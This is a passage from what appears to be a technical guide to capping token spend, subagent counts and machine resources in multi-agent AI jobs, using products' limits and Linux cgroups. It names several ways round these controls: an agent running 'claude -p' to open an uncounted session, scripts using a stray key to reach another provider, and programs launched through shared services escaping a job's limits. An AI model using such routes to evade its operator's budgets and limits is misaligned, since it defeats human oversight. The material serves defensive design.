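Anthropic has a similar limit, `max_tokens`, which its *adaptive thinking* describes as a hard cap on a request's reasoning and answer combined. Some models also accept an older setting, `budget_tokens`, as a reasoning budget, but Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes it as a target that the model may not follow exactly. A reservation should therefore use `max_tokens`.

Khan's own remedy for Anthropic's models starts from a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, which is only a target. The paper also appears to contain an arithmetic error, since 1,024 tokens at $15 per million cost 1,536 of Khan's units, not the 15,360 given.

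With a combined limit, the software can reserve the cost of a call to a reasoning model as it does for any other model, but the reservations are large. OpenAI's suggested starting allowance of 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output would cost $1.25 at $50 per million. If a call used only 2,000 of those tokens, its output would cost $0.10, less than a twelfth of the amount reserved. A $10 budget could cover at most eight such calls at once. Operators can lower the limit as they learn how much reasoning their tasks need.

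Settlement depends on accurate usage reports. If a provider's report leaves out some tokens, the software returns too much money to the balance, and later calls can spend it. Khan simulated this with 1,000 sessions for each level of error. No sessions exceeded their budgets when the reports were accurate, but 666 did when the reports showed half the true usage. When the reports showed a fifth, all 1,000 sessions exceeded their budgets, by an average of 138% of the budget.

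In a similar simulation where reports showed a fifth of the true usage, checking the ledger against the bill every three calls reduced the share of sessions that overshot to 59% and the average overshoot to 23%. This would be hard with real providers whose billing data arrives minutes later. The software could instead keep every reservation in full. It would then not need the usage reports, but with the default estimates most of the budget would go unused.

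When the software can't tell whether a call went through, it should keep the reservation until it finds out.

### Checking only before the next agent starts

The Rust library car_multi, which coordinates groups of agents, checks the budget even less often. It adds up the tokens and costs that agents report when they finish. According to its *budget.rs*, it checks this total only before starting another agent and never interrupts one that is running.

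The bound derived earlier still applies, except that m is now the number of tokens an agent uses in its whole run. Suppose a job has a budget of 1,000,000 tokens and starts ten agents together, each of which uses 400,000. The software checks the budget once for each agent, but no agent has reported its use yet, so every check shows no tokens used and all ten start. The job uses 4,000,000 tokens. If the agents had run one after another, the software would have started three and refused the fourth, for a total of 1,200,000.

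The developers accept this overshoot deliberately. In a code comment, they warn other programmers not to put a lock around the spending check. A lock alone would not help, because the software has no cost estimate to reserve for each agent. It could reserve a fixed allowance instead, but something else would then have to stop each agent when its allowance ran out.

Two other choices also weaken the limit. The software does not check the budget before starting the job's first agent, because a budget of zero would otherwise prevent the job from starting. It also doesn't count a failed agent's usage, because the agent returns no usage report. If ten agents each use 300,000 tokens and then crash, the ledger still shows zero. A job that keeps restarting a failing agent could therefore run indefinitely under a token limit, unless the operator also limits the number of agents.

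car_multi does handle refusals carefully. If the budget runs out before an agent can combine the others' answers, the software joins the answers together itself or takes the first vote, so the user still receives the work already paid for. If it runs out before a reviewer can check the work, the software stops and reports that the budget is exhausted, because passing or failing unreviewed work would be misleading.

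## Limiting how many agents start, and stopping them all

A job that keeps restarting a failing agent needs a limit on the number of agents as well as a token budget. Agent software uses four such limits, but a job can still grow in some way under each of them.

| Limit | What it restricts | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Generations of subagents | The number of children each agent has |
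| Children per agent | Children of one agent, usually at one time | Generations, and replacements for finished children |
| Agents running at once | Subagents running anywhere in the tree | The total number over time |
| Agents ever started | All starts during the job | The tokens each agent uses |

### What each limit leaves open

With a depth limit of 1, subagents cannot delegate, but the main agent can still start 10,000 of them. A limit of five subagents per agent prevents that, but without a depth limit each subagent can start five of its own, and so on without end.

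A limit on how many subagents are active at once also lets a main agent replace finished ones indefinitely. If it may have five active subagents and each finishes in five minutes, it can start 60 an hour, or 1,440 a day, without exceeding the limit. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project that worked this way. Sixteen agents ran in parallel, but the project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, or about $10 a session. A limit of 16 sessions at once would not have restricted it, while a limit of 1,000 sessions in total would have stopped it about halfway.

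Limiting how many agents a job can ever start bounds its total token use. If a job may start N subagents and each agent may use L tokens, the whole tree can use at most (N + 1) × L tokens, whatever its shape. With 30 subagents and a limit of 100,000 tokens per agent, the maximum is 3.1 million. The operator can also use the budget to choose N. If a subagent needs at least 40,000 tokens to do anything useful, a budget of 1,000,000 tokens can support at most 25.

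The formula holds only if L covers an agent's whole life. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code subagent that reaches its `maxTurns` limit returns partial work, and the model can then resume it. The resumed run keeps the same identifier, so software that counts identifiers would not count it. Counting each resumption as a new start is safer.

The harness can apply all four limits whenever an agent asks for a subagent:

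1. Check that the job is still accepting new agents.
2. Read the parent's depth from the ledger and refuse the request if the child would be too deep.
3. Compare the parent's active children, the tree's running agents and the job's total starts with their limits.
4. If the request passes, add the child to all three counts, set aside its allowance, and only then start it.

As with a reservation, no other request may interrupt these steps. If a subagent later fails, the harness frees its place among the running agents but does not lower the count of total starts, so a job can restart a failing agent only until it reaches the limit on starts.

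An agent can bypass these checks by starting another agent as an ordinary program. Claude Code's limit on the number of running subagents applies within one session and blocks only subagents that the model starts with its Agent tool. An agent with permission to run shell commands could use `claude -p` to open a new session with its own limits. The harness would not count that session, but the ledger would still record its tokens if the job's credential were the only one available to the session.

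### OpenClaw's limit of 3,905 active subagents

According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, subagents can by default delegate down to depth 5, and each agent can have five active children. If no wider limit applies, the number of active subagents can reach

5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905.

If each agent can start up to five children and the depth limit is 5, a single root agent can lead to at most 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents, about four fifths of them in the last generation. Reducing the depth limit to 2 lowers the maximum to 5 + 25 = 30. Keeping the depth limit at 5 but allowing only two children per agent lowers it to 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62.

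A third setting, `maxConcurrent`, also limits running subagents and is 8 by default. In early September 2026, OpenClaw described it as a global cap, which would have limited the whole tree to eight running subagents. By late October, OpenClaw described it as a limit for each session that starts subagents, so a subagent's children count toward that subagent's limit and not the main agent's. Since an agent can have only five active children by default, it never reaches the limit of eight, and nothing in these settings keeps the tree below 3,905 subagents.

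One possible reason for the change is that a cap across the whole tree can halt a job. Suppose eight subagents fill all eight places, and each starts a child and waits for its answer. The children cannot run until a place is free, and each parent keeps its place until its child finishes. The harness can avoid this by freeing a parent's place while it waits, or by refusing the extra child at once so that the parent does the work itself. Claude Code takes the second approach and includes an instruction not to retry in its error message.

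A real job would probably run out of memory or reach a provider's rate limit long before it had 3,905 active subagents. OpenClaw notes that all subagents share the resources of one server process, and advises operators to treat `maxConcurrent` as a safety valve. OpenClaw's three settings limit how many subagents can be active at one time, but not how many a job can start in total.

### Default limits in three products

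Hermes Agent, made by Nous Research, starts from the opposite assumption to OpenClaw's. According to the company's *Subagent Delegation*, subagents cannot delegate unless the operator raises the depth limit. The table compares the defaults as the three makers described them in autumn 2026.

| | Claude Code and Agent SDK | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 23 | October 25 | October 23 |
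| Depth | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Children per agent | No separate limit | 5 active | 10 at once |
| Running at once in the tree | 20 per session | No limit listed | No limit listed |
| Ever started | No limit | No limit listed | 2 in one-shot runs |
| Spending | Agent SDK can cap a whole call, but the cap is off by default | No cap among these settings | No cap among the delegation settings |

Of the three, only Anthropic's software limits how many subagents run at once across the tree. The limit is twenty per session, whether the main agent started all of them or other subagents started some. At the depth limit, Claude Code normally removes the tool for starting subagents, so an agent at that depth has to do its work itself.

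Claude Code does not enforce the limit of 20 in sessions that use its ultracode setting. A finished subagent that resumes counts toward the limit but is not checked against it, so resumptions can push the number past 20. Subagents that a user starts by hand also count, but Claude Code never refuses them. Dynamic workflows and agent teams have their own limits. Anthropic warns that some limits are missing or have different defaults in releases before Claude Code 2.1.219.

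The depth and concurrency limits matter more with models that delegate readily. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models. With its standard system prompt, Claude Code therefore tells Opus 5 not to start subagents unless someone asks. A developer who writes a different prompt loses that instruction, but the enforced limits still apply.

Hermes's limit of 10 applies to each parent, and the operator can raise it to any number. Hermes rejects a single call to start more than 10 subagents. An accepted call takes up only one of the parent's 10 places, however many subagents it starts, so a main agent could apparently have 100 running. A separate limit on how many it can start per turn would slow this down.

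If the operator allows deeper trees, the number of subagents multiplies with each generation, as it does in OpenClaw. Nous Research warns that three children per agent and a depth of 3 can produce 27 subagents in the last generation. The two generations above them bring the total to 39. At the default of 10 children per agent, a depth of 3 would allow 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 subagents, not counting the extra ones from larger calls.

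Hermes allows at most two subagent starts in a one-shot run, which answers a single prompt and then exits. Nous Research found that most subagents in its one-shot benchmark runs were checking the main agent's work, and each had to read the project again. Hermes also limits each subagent to 250 turns and shows the cost of each branch while a job runs, but that display saves money only if someone is watching it.

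An operator should check what a product counts as an active agent. In the case described earlier, OpenAI's Codex kept counting subagents that the user had not closed toward its limit, and eventually blocked new ones. In Claude Code, a finished subagent no longer counts toward the limit. Two products with the same limit of 20 could therefore behave quite differently in a long session.

### A team of 1,000 agents

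Some jobs need far more agents than these defaults allow. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The researchers fixed the team in advance at one lead and 999 helpers. The lead could assign work to the helpers, but Martin lists no tool for starting more agents. The depth, number of children and number of starts were therefore all known before the job began.

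The number of agents did not determine the cost. The team used a third of the roughly 6 billion output tokens that an earlier project had used, which is about 2 billion, or 2 million for each of its 1,000 agents. At the Fable 5.1 price of $50 per million, the output alone would cost about $100,000. A limit of 100,000 output tokens per agent would have kept the total to at most 100 million, a twentieth as many.

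Hardware also limits how many agents can run at once. When the researchers ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processor capacity ran out. For the larger team, they gave each agent a sandbox, an isolated environment, on its own small virtual machine, so one agent's test program could no longer use up memory the others needed.

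The sandboxes had no internet access. Each connected only to a gateway, which forwarded the agents' requests to the model and to a shared code repository and database. dev112's scripts used a stray key to contact another provider, which a script in one of these sandboxes could not do. Because every model request went through the gateway, it would also be a suitable place to enforce one token budget for all 1,000 agents.

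The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. Recording work this way also makes a large team easier to stop, because an agent that stops suddenly loses only what it has not yet recorded. During the run, the harness reminded the lead 19 times how much time was left and encouraged it to continue. Such reminders can help a model plan, but other software still has to end the run when the time is up.

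### Why stopping the parent first can leave children running

Stopping a job's main agent stops the whole job if every parent waits for its children and the software stops them along with it. But subagents often run in the background, and may continue after their parent has finished. For example, when a developer using the Agent SDK turns off Claude Code's fork mode, nested subagents start in the background and their parent does not wait for them. If one outlasts its parent, it reports to the main conversation instead. A background subagent can also leave a shell command running after its own turn ends.

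Even software that tries to stop the children can miss some of them:

1. The harness lists the main agent's descendants and finds subagents A, B and C.
2. Before the harness reaches A, A starts subagent D.
3. The harness stops the main agent, A, B and C.
4. D continues to spend, although no running agent is waiting for its result.

If only A has a record of D, stopping A also removes the easiest way to find D. The harness should therefore keep its own list of every agent in the job. To stop them all, it should first refuse new starts and then read the list.

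An agent that has stopped may also start again. In Claude Code, the model can stop a subagent and later resume it by sending it a message, and some subagents can send such messages too. Anthropic says that if a user stopped the subagent, Claude Code refuses messages from the model, although the user can still resume the subagent by hand. A harness shutting down a whole job needs to apply this stricter rule to every agent in the job.

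### The shutdown procedure

A safe shutdown has five steps.

1. Refuse new starts. The harness marks the job as closing, then rejects new subagents, resumptions and automatic restarts. It also cancels any runs that the job has scheduled for later. In Hermes, for example, a scheduled job is a separate agent run that continues even if the user stops the agent that created it.
2. Tell the agents to save their work. Each may make one last model call from a closing allowance, which the ledger has held back since the agent started. The gateway refuses all other model calls, including those from scripts. The harness sets a deadline, such as two minutes, and does not wait for agents that miss it.
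3. Cancel the descendants. The harness works from the last generation upwards, so that each parent can receive its children's partial results. It then reads the list again and repeats the step if any agent is still running.
4. End their processes. The kernel can end everything in the job's cgroup, including programs whose agents have already stopped.
5. Confirm that nothing still spends. No agent or program should be running, the ledger should hold no unsettled reservations, and the provider's records should show no new use. Those records can lag by several minutes, so the harness has to check them again later.

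Suppose the date-library job has a budget of 1,000,000 tokens and four agents, and the ledger reserves 40,000 tokens for each agent's last call. The shutdown begins when only these 160,000 reserved tokens are left and one subagent still has a call in progress.

| Event | Spent | Reserved for a call | Closing allowance | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness refuses new starts | 800,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 | 0 |
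| Call in progress finishes | 830,000 | 0 | 160,000 | 10,000 |
| Three subagents save their work and stop | 905,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 55,000 |
| Harness ends the script and test runner | 905,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 55,000 |
| Main agent writes its report and stops | 930,000 | 0 | 0 | 70,000 |

The main agent stops last because it has to combine the others' results. The free tokens stay unused because the job no longer accepts ordinary calls.

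The closing allowance can take up much of the budget, because an agent normally has to resend its whole conversation to write even a short summary. With 20 agents running, the same allowance would hold back 800,000 of the million tokens. Limiting how many agents run at once therefore also limits how much the ledger must hold back. The harness can avoid holding back most of these tokens by storing each agent's latest output itself, which doesn't require another model call. When a user stops a subagent in Hermes, the subagent returns the last text it wrote, and its own children return their partial results to it in the same way.

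Existing products carry out parts of this procedure. When a job reaches the Agent SDK's spending cap, Claude Code first blocks new subagents, then stops those in the background and ends the query. When the last user leaves a Hermes session in the terminal, Hermes interrupts its background subagents and blocks new ones until someone reopens the session. But programs that the main agent started in the background keep running, so the operator has to stop them separately.

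In OpenClaw, cancelling an agent also cancels its descendants. If a user resets a conversation and OpenClaw cannot cancel every child, it reports the failure before clearing anything. The user can then see which tasks remain and try again. Clearing the conversation first would hide the tasks still running.

A status message is weaker evidence that a subagent has stopped than a check of the processes and the ledger. If a background subagent in Hermes makes no progress for 450 seconds, or 1,200 seconds while a tool is running, Hermes interrupts it and waits another 120 seconds. If the subagent still has not returned, Hermes records it as stalled and frees its place for new work, even though it could still be running and waiting for a paid model call.

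If an agent is causing damage, such as deleting records from a live database, the operator should skip the second step, which would give it two more minutes and another model call. In that case, the harness refuses new starts and immediately cuts off the job's access to models and other services. It then ends the agents and their programs together, even if this loses unfinished work.

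## Counting launched programs with operating-system controls

When an agent runs a test suite, the harness starts one program, but that program may start dozens more without notifying the harness. Limits on subagents don't apply to any of these programs. The kernel handles every program launch, so it can count and limit them all if the operator groups the programs by job.

### How one program becomes thousands

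A running program is a process. The Linux manual's *fork(2)* page explains that a process creates another by calling `fork`, which duplicates the calling process. The original is the parent and the copy is the child. The child then usually replaces its copied code with a different program, such as a compiler. Each process has one parent, so the first process and its descendants form a process tree. In the date-library job, the test runner might start eight workers, and each worker might start one helper program, for a total of 17 processes including the test runner.

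Forking takes little time or memory because parent and child share memory until one of them changes it. A small mistake can therefore create a huge number of processes quickly. A fork bomb is a program whose copies keep making more copies. If every process forks every 10 milliseconds, the number of processes doubles each time, so one process becomes 1,024 in a tenth of a second and would pass a million in a fifth of a second.

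Agents can set off fork bombs by accident. Chen (2026) relays an account of an attack on the package for LiteLLM, the gateway described earlier. A plugin in the code editor Cursor had pulled in the package indirectly. The malicious version contained a file that Python runs whenever it starts. The file started another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and this continued until the machine crashed. The attackers had not intended the fork bomb, which was a bug in their malware.

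*Fixing Claude Code's process forking bug* describes how a user account on a Mac reached its process limit without any attacker involved. Claude Code used `pgrep` to list its own child processes, but an outdated copy of `pgrep` ignored the filter and listed every process on the machine. The developer suspects that Claude Code then ran `pgrep` again for each process on the list. Thousands of finished processes remained in the system's records and counted toward that limit. The developer could not open a terminal window or even a browser tab to investigate, because each needed a new process.

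### Why the older limits resemble per-agent caps

Linux has long let users limit a process's resources, often with the `ulimit` command. According to the Linux manual's *getrlimit(2)* page, a child inherits its parent's limits, and an ordinary process can lower its hard limit but never raise it. These limits therefore seem to work like a budget that passes safely down the process tree.

But the child inherits only the limit, and the kernel starts its processor-time counter at zero. With a limit of 60 seconds, a test runner and 100 workers can use 101 × 60 = 6,060 seconds. A program can also run for 59 seconds and fork a child that continues with a fresh 60 seconds, and its descendants can repeat this indefinitely. The limit on a process's address space, the range of memory it can use, also applies to each process separately, so a 2 GB limit would allow those 101 processes 202 GB in total.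 Both limits work like the per-agent token cap, which each new subagent also receives in full.

The limit on the number of processes is too broad for budgeting a single job because it counts all the processes and threads (separate lines of execution within a process) that belong to one user account. If jobs A and B run under the same account with a limit of 1,000, and A has 990 processes, B can start only ten. According to the Linux manual, the kernel does not enforce this limit on the root user, who has full control of the machine.

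The developer with the `pgrep` problem used this limit as a temporary remedy. A short script started Claude Code with a limit of 1,000 processes and left the limit for the terminal and browser unchanged. The next time Claude Code went wrong, the developer could still open a terminal, find the process responsible and stop it. The process count then fell to about 542. The remaining processes still counted toward Claude Code's limit, so it could start fewer than 460 of its own, and opening more browser tabs would have reduced that number further.

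A separate program can also watch the process tree. Trailor describes a runaway tree of agent processes that crashed a machine, even though the software had a load check, a timeout and caps on concurrency. All of these ran inside the tree and failed with it. Trailor then added a watcher outside the tree that checks the user's process count every five seconds. If the count exceeds 1,000, the watcher signals the agents' processes to stop, waits 30 seconds and kills any that remain. This can stop a tree that grows slowly, but the fork bomb described above would pass 1,000 processes in a tenth of a second, so a reliable limit has to apply at the moment of the fork.

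### How control groups work

A control group, or cgroup, lets the kernel apply such a limit to a whole set of processes. Cgroups appeared in Linux 2.6.24, according to a manual page published by Arch Linux. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), part of the kernel's official documentation, describes the current design, version 2.

Every process belongs to exactly one group, and the kernel puts each new child in its parent's group. A program therefore cannot escape its group's limits by forking. Each group appears as a directory, and the operator sets limits by writing values to files in it.

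| File | What it does |
|---|---|
| `pids.max` | Makes `fork` fail once the group has this many processes and threads |
| `memory.high` | Above this amount, slows the group's processes and tries to recover memory from them |
| `memory.max` | Sets a hard limit, at which the kernel kills processes if it cannot recover enough memory |
| `cpu.max` | Limits the group's processor time in each short period |
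| `cgroup.freeze` | Pauses every process in the group and the groups below it |
| `cgroup.kill` | Kills every process in the group and the groups below it |

Groups can contain other groups. A parent group's totals include everything below it, and no group below it can override its limits. The children's limits may add up to more than the parent's, as in the ancestor charging described earlier. If a job has a limit of 8 GB and each of its three test runs has a limit of 4 GB, any one run can use 4 GB, but the three together cannot use more than 8 GB.

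A group that divides memory among child groups normally cannot contain processes of its own. The program that runs the agents therefore needs its own child group, alongside the groups for its tools. A budget check then cannot miss use by processes directly in the parent group, because there are none.

`pids.max` counts threads, so a program with 64 threads counts as 64 toward the limit. A limit based only on the number of programs may therefore stop an ordinary build. A fork bomb in a group with a limit of 200 can reach that limit, but every further fork fails. The existing processes may keep calling `fork` and using processor time until someone kills the group.

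The kernel never kills a process to enforce `memory.high`, and a group may exceed that limit under extreme conditions. Heo recommends it as the main control because it gives a supervising program time to grant more memory or end the work. When a group reaches `memory.max`, the kernel may kill one process and leave others waiting for it. Setting `memory.oom.group` makes the kernel kill the whole group together, which is often better for a test run.

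A harness that kills processes one at a time from a list can miss new children, as it can with agents. The `cgroup.kill` file avoids this because the kernel accounts for forks during the shutdown. The harness can then confirm that the job's programs have stopped by checking the group's `cgroup.events` file, which shows whether any live process remains.

### Letting a job manage its own groups

An operator can delegate a group by letting an ordinary user create and manage groups inside it. The user can write to the group's directory and to the files that organise processes, but not to the files that set the group's own limits. A harness with these permissions can divide a job's 8 GB among its tool calls but cannot raise that limit.

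The user also cannot move processes out of the delegated group. To move a process, an ordinary user needs write access to the nearest group that contains both its old and new locations. Suppose one user manages jobs A and B, and the operator controls the group above them. The user can rearrange processes within A, but cannot move one from A to B to have its memory counted against B.

These protections apply to ordinary users. A program with root access could change the limits or move itself to another group, so agents should run without that access. The operator can also limit how many groups the user creates and how deeply they nest. By default, there is no limit on either.

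### A layout for one job

Suppose the date-library job may use up to 8 GB of memory, four processor cores, and 400 processes and threads. The harness gives the job one group, with child groups for the agents' own program and for each tool call.

| Group | Contents | `memory.high` | `memory.max` | `pids.max` | Processor limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `job-7f3a` | Child groups only | None | 8 GB | 400 | 4 cores |
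| `job-7f3a/agents` | Program that runs the four agents | None | 1 GB | 100 | None |
| `job-7f3a/tool-1` | Test runner | 4 GB | 5 GB | 200 | 3 cores |
| `job-7f3a/tool-2` | Time-zone script | 0.5 GB | 1 GB | 20 | 1 core |

"None" means the group has no limit of its own, but the job's limit still applies. In `cpu.max`, a limit of four cores would be `400000 100000`, or 400,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000 microseconds of elapsed time.

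The harness sets up the job once and repeats steps 2 to 5 for every tool call:

1. Create `job-7f3a`, set its limits, and turn on the memory, process and processor controls for its child groups. All three are off by default, and without them the child groups have no files in which to set these limits.
2. Create a group for the tool call and set its limits.
3. Start the program inside that group. If the harness moved the program there later, any children it had already started would stay in the old group, and so would the charge for memory it was already using.
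4. When the command finishes, read `memory.peak` and `cpu.stat`, and record the peak memory and total processor time in the ledger under `job-7f3a`.
5. Check for programs still running in the background. Kill them, or keep the group open and continue to count them. Then remove the group once it is empty.

The kernel returns an error on any attempt to remove a group that contains live processes. A harness that checks for this error will detect a background program that the agent forgot to stop.

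If a faulty test forks without end, it can fill the 200 places in `tool-1`, but the other groups keep their places. If the whole job shared one group, the test could take all the remaining places, and the agent could not start a command to find out what had happened. The developer with the `pgrep` problem was in much the same position.

The three child groups have memory limits of 1 GB, 5 GB and 1 GB, which total 7 GB. A tool call that uses too much memory will therefore reach its own limit before the job reaches its 8 GB limit, and the kernel will kill only processes in that tool call's group. If the harness added a second test run with a 5 GB limit, the total would be 12 GB. Two test runs using 4 GB each could then bring the job to its limit without either reaching its own. The kernel might then kill any process in the job, including the one that runs the agents. The harness can prevent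 this by making the second test run wait.

### Turning a processor rate into a total

The `cpu.max` file limits how fast a job can use processor time. With a limit of four cores, a job can use four core-hours every hour, or 96 a day, for as long as it runs. A program that reaches the limit runs more slowly but does not stop. The same is true of `io.max`, which limits how fast a group reads from and writes to a disk.

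A separate supervisor has to limit total processor time because none of the cgroup files does. It regularly reads the job's `cpu.stat` file, which contains the processor time that the group and everything below it have used. When the total reaches the budget, the supervisor writes 1 to `cgroup.kill`.

If a job can use at most R cores and the supervisor checks every t seconds, the job can overshoot its budget by up to R × t seconds of processor time, plus whatever it uses while the kernel is ending its processes. For a budget of two core-hours, or 7,200 seconds, a job on four cores can use about four seconds between checks if the supervisor checks every second, and 240 seconds if it checks once a minute. The supervisor can stay within the budget by stopping the job slightly early.

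The margin can be this small because processor time, unlike token use, accumulates steadily and the kernel reports it while a program runs.

The supervisor should run outside the job's group, or a memory shortage in the job could kill it. The supervisor also needs a deadline in elapsed time, because a program that sleeps or waits for a reply uses almost no processor time.

### What coding agents use

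*AgentCgroup* (2026) examined the machine resources that coding agents needed in 144 runs on tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark of software-engineering problems. The runs used two models, Claude Haiku and GLM. Memory use rose in short bursts from a baseline of about 185 MB, peaking at up to 15.4 times a run's average.

With Haiku, 98.5% of the memory bursts happened during tool calls, so a limit on each tool call would cover nearly all of them. With GLM, only 67.3% happened during tool calls, so the agents' own program needs a memory limit too, as in the layout above.

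Setting aside a fixed amount of memory for each agent is wasteful when peak use is far above average use. Suppose 20 agents average 250 MB each but occasionally need 15 times as much, or 3.75 GB. Reserving the peak amount for every agent would take 75 GB, although their average use totals 5 GB. If no more than four agents peak at once and the rest use 250 MB each, 19 GB is enough. A shared limit on a parent group lets the agents use the same spare memory at different times, but the operator has to decide what happens if too many peak together.

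A token budget does not reliably predict memory use. The correlation between a run's output tokens and its peak memory was −0.14, so a linear relationship would explain only about 2% of the variation in peak memory. Past runs don't reliably predict memory use either. Repeated runs of the same task varied in duration by a factor of 1.8, and agents that kept retrying a step could accumulate memory during a single run.

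Tool calls and starting agents and containers (isolated environments with their own files and programs) took 55–60% of the time needed for a task. An account that covers only model use would therefore miss more than half of the job's running time. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) also reports significant waste in systems that combine remote models with local tool containers, because these systems take little account of changes in demand.

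### A group for every tool call

The software in *AgentCgroup* gives each tool call its own group. Many agents run commands through the Bash shell, so a small wrapper intercepts each Bash command and creates a temporary group for it. When the command ends, the wrapper records its peak memory and duration, then removes the group. The agent framework doesn't need any changes. A program the agent launches another way would not get its own group, but the group for the whole job could still limit it.

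An ordinary monitoring program may react too slowly to a burst of memory use, because receiving a warning from the kernel, choosing a response and writing a new limit takes tens of milliseconds. By then the burst may have ended, or the kernel may have killed a process. *AgentCgroup* instead uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an operator load small programs for the kernel to run at certain points. When a tool call uses too much memory, the kernel first delays its requests for more and then, if necessary, freezes the call.

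The agent can also state how much memory it expects to need, for example by declaring `memory:high` before running a test suite. If the kernel kills a tool call anyway, the wrapper reports the command's memory use to the agent and suggests a smaller task. The agent could then run fewer tests at once. An agent that always asks for a high limit still cannot exceed the limit on its job.

The evaluation replayed the memory use of three recorded runs at 50 times their original speed. One high-priority run peaked at 421 MB, and two low-priority runs peaked at 406 MB each. Together they could need up to 1,233 MB.

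| Test | Without AgentCgroup | With AgentCgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 MB available: runs that survived | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 1,300 MB available: 95th-percentile wait for memory, high-priority run | 70.97 ms | 50.14 ms |

In the tighter test, the software delayed the low-priority runs' memory requests 239 times, and the high-priority run took 2.8% longer. With more memory available, the 95th-percentile wait time for requests fell by 29%.

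These results are preliminary. The difference in survival was a single process, and recorded runs cannot react to messages, so the test did not show whether agents would choose smaller tasks when told to. The prototype also needed kernel changes that Linux developers were still reviewing. Operators can already build the layout above without those changes, because `memory.high` slows processes in standard Linux, but `memory.high` alone does not provide the prototype's rules for favouring one job over another.

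### Why killing an agent costs more than killing a program

If the kernel kills a test runner, the agent can read the error and run the tests again. Killing the agent's own program does more damage, and *AgentCgroup* describes three consequences. Starting a large container again is slow, and in the measured runs it took 31–48% of total task time. The agent also loses the conversation it held in memory. Finally, a new run may approach the problem differently and not reach the solution the first run was close to.

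The lost conversation can be recovered if the program keeps a copy elsewhere, although the paper treats it as impossible to recover. A harness that saves each message to disk can restart the agent from its last complete step, but the model has to reread the whole conversation. Rereading 200,000 tokens costs $2 at the Fable 5.1 price for fresh input.

When memory runs short, the harness should first slow or pause tool calls, then kill the ones it can easily repeat, and stop an agent only if that is not enough. Pausing a process stops it from using processor time but does not by itself free its memory. Pausing an agent also doesn't cancel a model request that has already reached the provider.

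### Tokens and prices are invisible to the kernel

The time-zone script would finish within the layout's processor, memory and process limits. If each of its 400 requests takes 5 milliseconds of processor time on the agents' machine, the script uses two seconds in total, however much the provider charges for its tokens. The job therefore still needs a token budget at the gateway.

Ordinary limits on memory and processor time would probably not have stopped the scripts in *My codex session hit its subscription limit*. But the scripts were child processes, so a harness could have put them in the same group as their session and killed the whole group when the session reached its subscription limit. This would have worked even though the kernel had no record of the scripts' cost.

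### Work that a shared service does for an agent

The kernel charges work to the process that does it, which may not be the process that requested it. Suppose a test sends a database a query that sorts 50 million records, using ten minutes of processor time and 3 GB of memory. If several jobs share the database, it runs in its own group, and the kernel charges the sort to that group. It charges the test's group only for sending the query and reading the result. If the database then reaches its memory limit, queries from every job may slow down or fail.

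An agent can also ask a service to launch a program for it, such as the background service that starts containers on many machines. The new program descends from the service, so the kernel normally puts it in the service's group or in one that the service chooses. The program may then escape the job's limits without breaking the rules on moving processes. An operator can prevent this by denying agents access to such services, or by making the service put each new program in the group of the job that asked for it.

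Shared files cause a smaller error. When a program reads a file, the kernel keeps a copy in memory and charges it to a group. If two identical test runs read the same 2 GB file, the first may be charged 2 GB and the second nothing, because the file is already in memory. According to Heo, it is not predictable which group the kernel will charge for memory that several groups use. An operator who sets a limit from one measured run may therefore set it 2 GB too low.

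Web servers had the same problem in the 1990s. Banga, Druschel and Mogul (1999) observed in *Resource Containers* that operating systems used the process both to isolate programs from each other and to decide whom to charge. One web server process might handle thousands of customers, and a single customer's request might involve several processes, so the operating system could not count what one request used.

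Their solution was to charge the activity instead of the process. A resource container is an account for one activity, such as answering one request. Each thread has a link to a container, and the kernel charges the thread's work to it. When the thread turns to another request, the server changes the link. A process can also pass a container to another process. With this design, a test could send its job's container to the database along with its query:

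1. The database receives the query and the container.
2. It links the thread that will do the sorting to that container.
3. The kernel charges the ten minutes of processor time to the job.
4. When the sort ends, the database links the thread to the next customer's container.

Banga and colleagues built this into the Digital UNIX operating system and tested it on a web server that also ran slower programs to generate some of its pages. Each program needed about two seconds of processor time. On the unmodified system, when four of them ran at once, the main server got only 40% of the processor and served simple pages at 44% of its maximum rate.

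The researchers then placed the containers for all the slower programs under one parent container, limited to 30% of processor time in one test and 10% in another. The system enforced both limits almost exactly. The server delivered simple pages at a nearly constant rate as the number of slower programs rose from one to five. Changing a thread's container took about one microsecond, compared with 338 microseconds to serve a simple page, so the accounting added very little overhead.

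The method works only if the service's developers add code that changes the container at the right moments. Banga and colleagues found that these changes were small but sometimes spread across much of a program. A service that links a thread to the wrong container charges the wrong job, just as a gateway does when an agent gives it the wrong user's name. The experiment limited shares of the processor, which are rates, so a total budget would still need a supervisor.

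Reumann, Mehra and colleagues later proposed "virtual services", which give each service on a machine its own resource budget and reduce interference between services that share a database or similar back end.

Linux cgroups have no equivalent of the database example. Linux can put threads of one process in different groups, but only within that process's own part of the hierarchy, so a database thread cannot join the group of the job it is serving. It cannot divide memory by thread. Moving the whole database between the jobs' groups would not work, because it may serve several jobs at once. Heo also advises against frequent moves because they are slow and leave memory charges in the old group.

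The simplest solution is to give each job its own copy of the service inside the job's group. The kernel then charges everything the service does to that job. The extra copies use more memory. If an idle test database takes 200 MB, 20 jobs need 4 GB for their databases before doing any work.

When jobs must share a service, the service can limit the resources each request uses and report that use to the ledger. If a job may send 100 queries and the database limits each to 30 seconds on one core, the job can use at most 50 minutes of the database's processor time.

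## Passing permissions and credentials to subagents

A shared service can charge the right job only if each request reliably identifies its job. A program that holds other credentials can bypass the job's account, as dev112's scripts did. A tree-wide budget therefore depends on which files, keys and services each subagent and program can reach.

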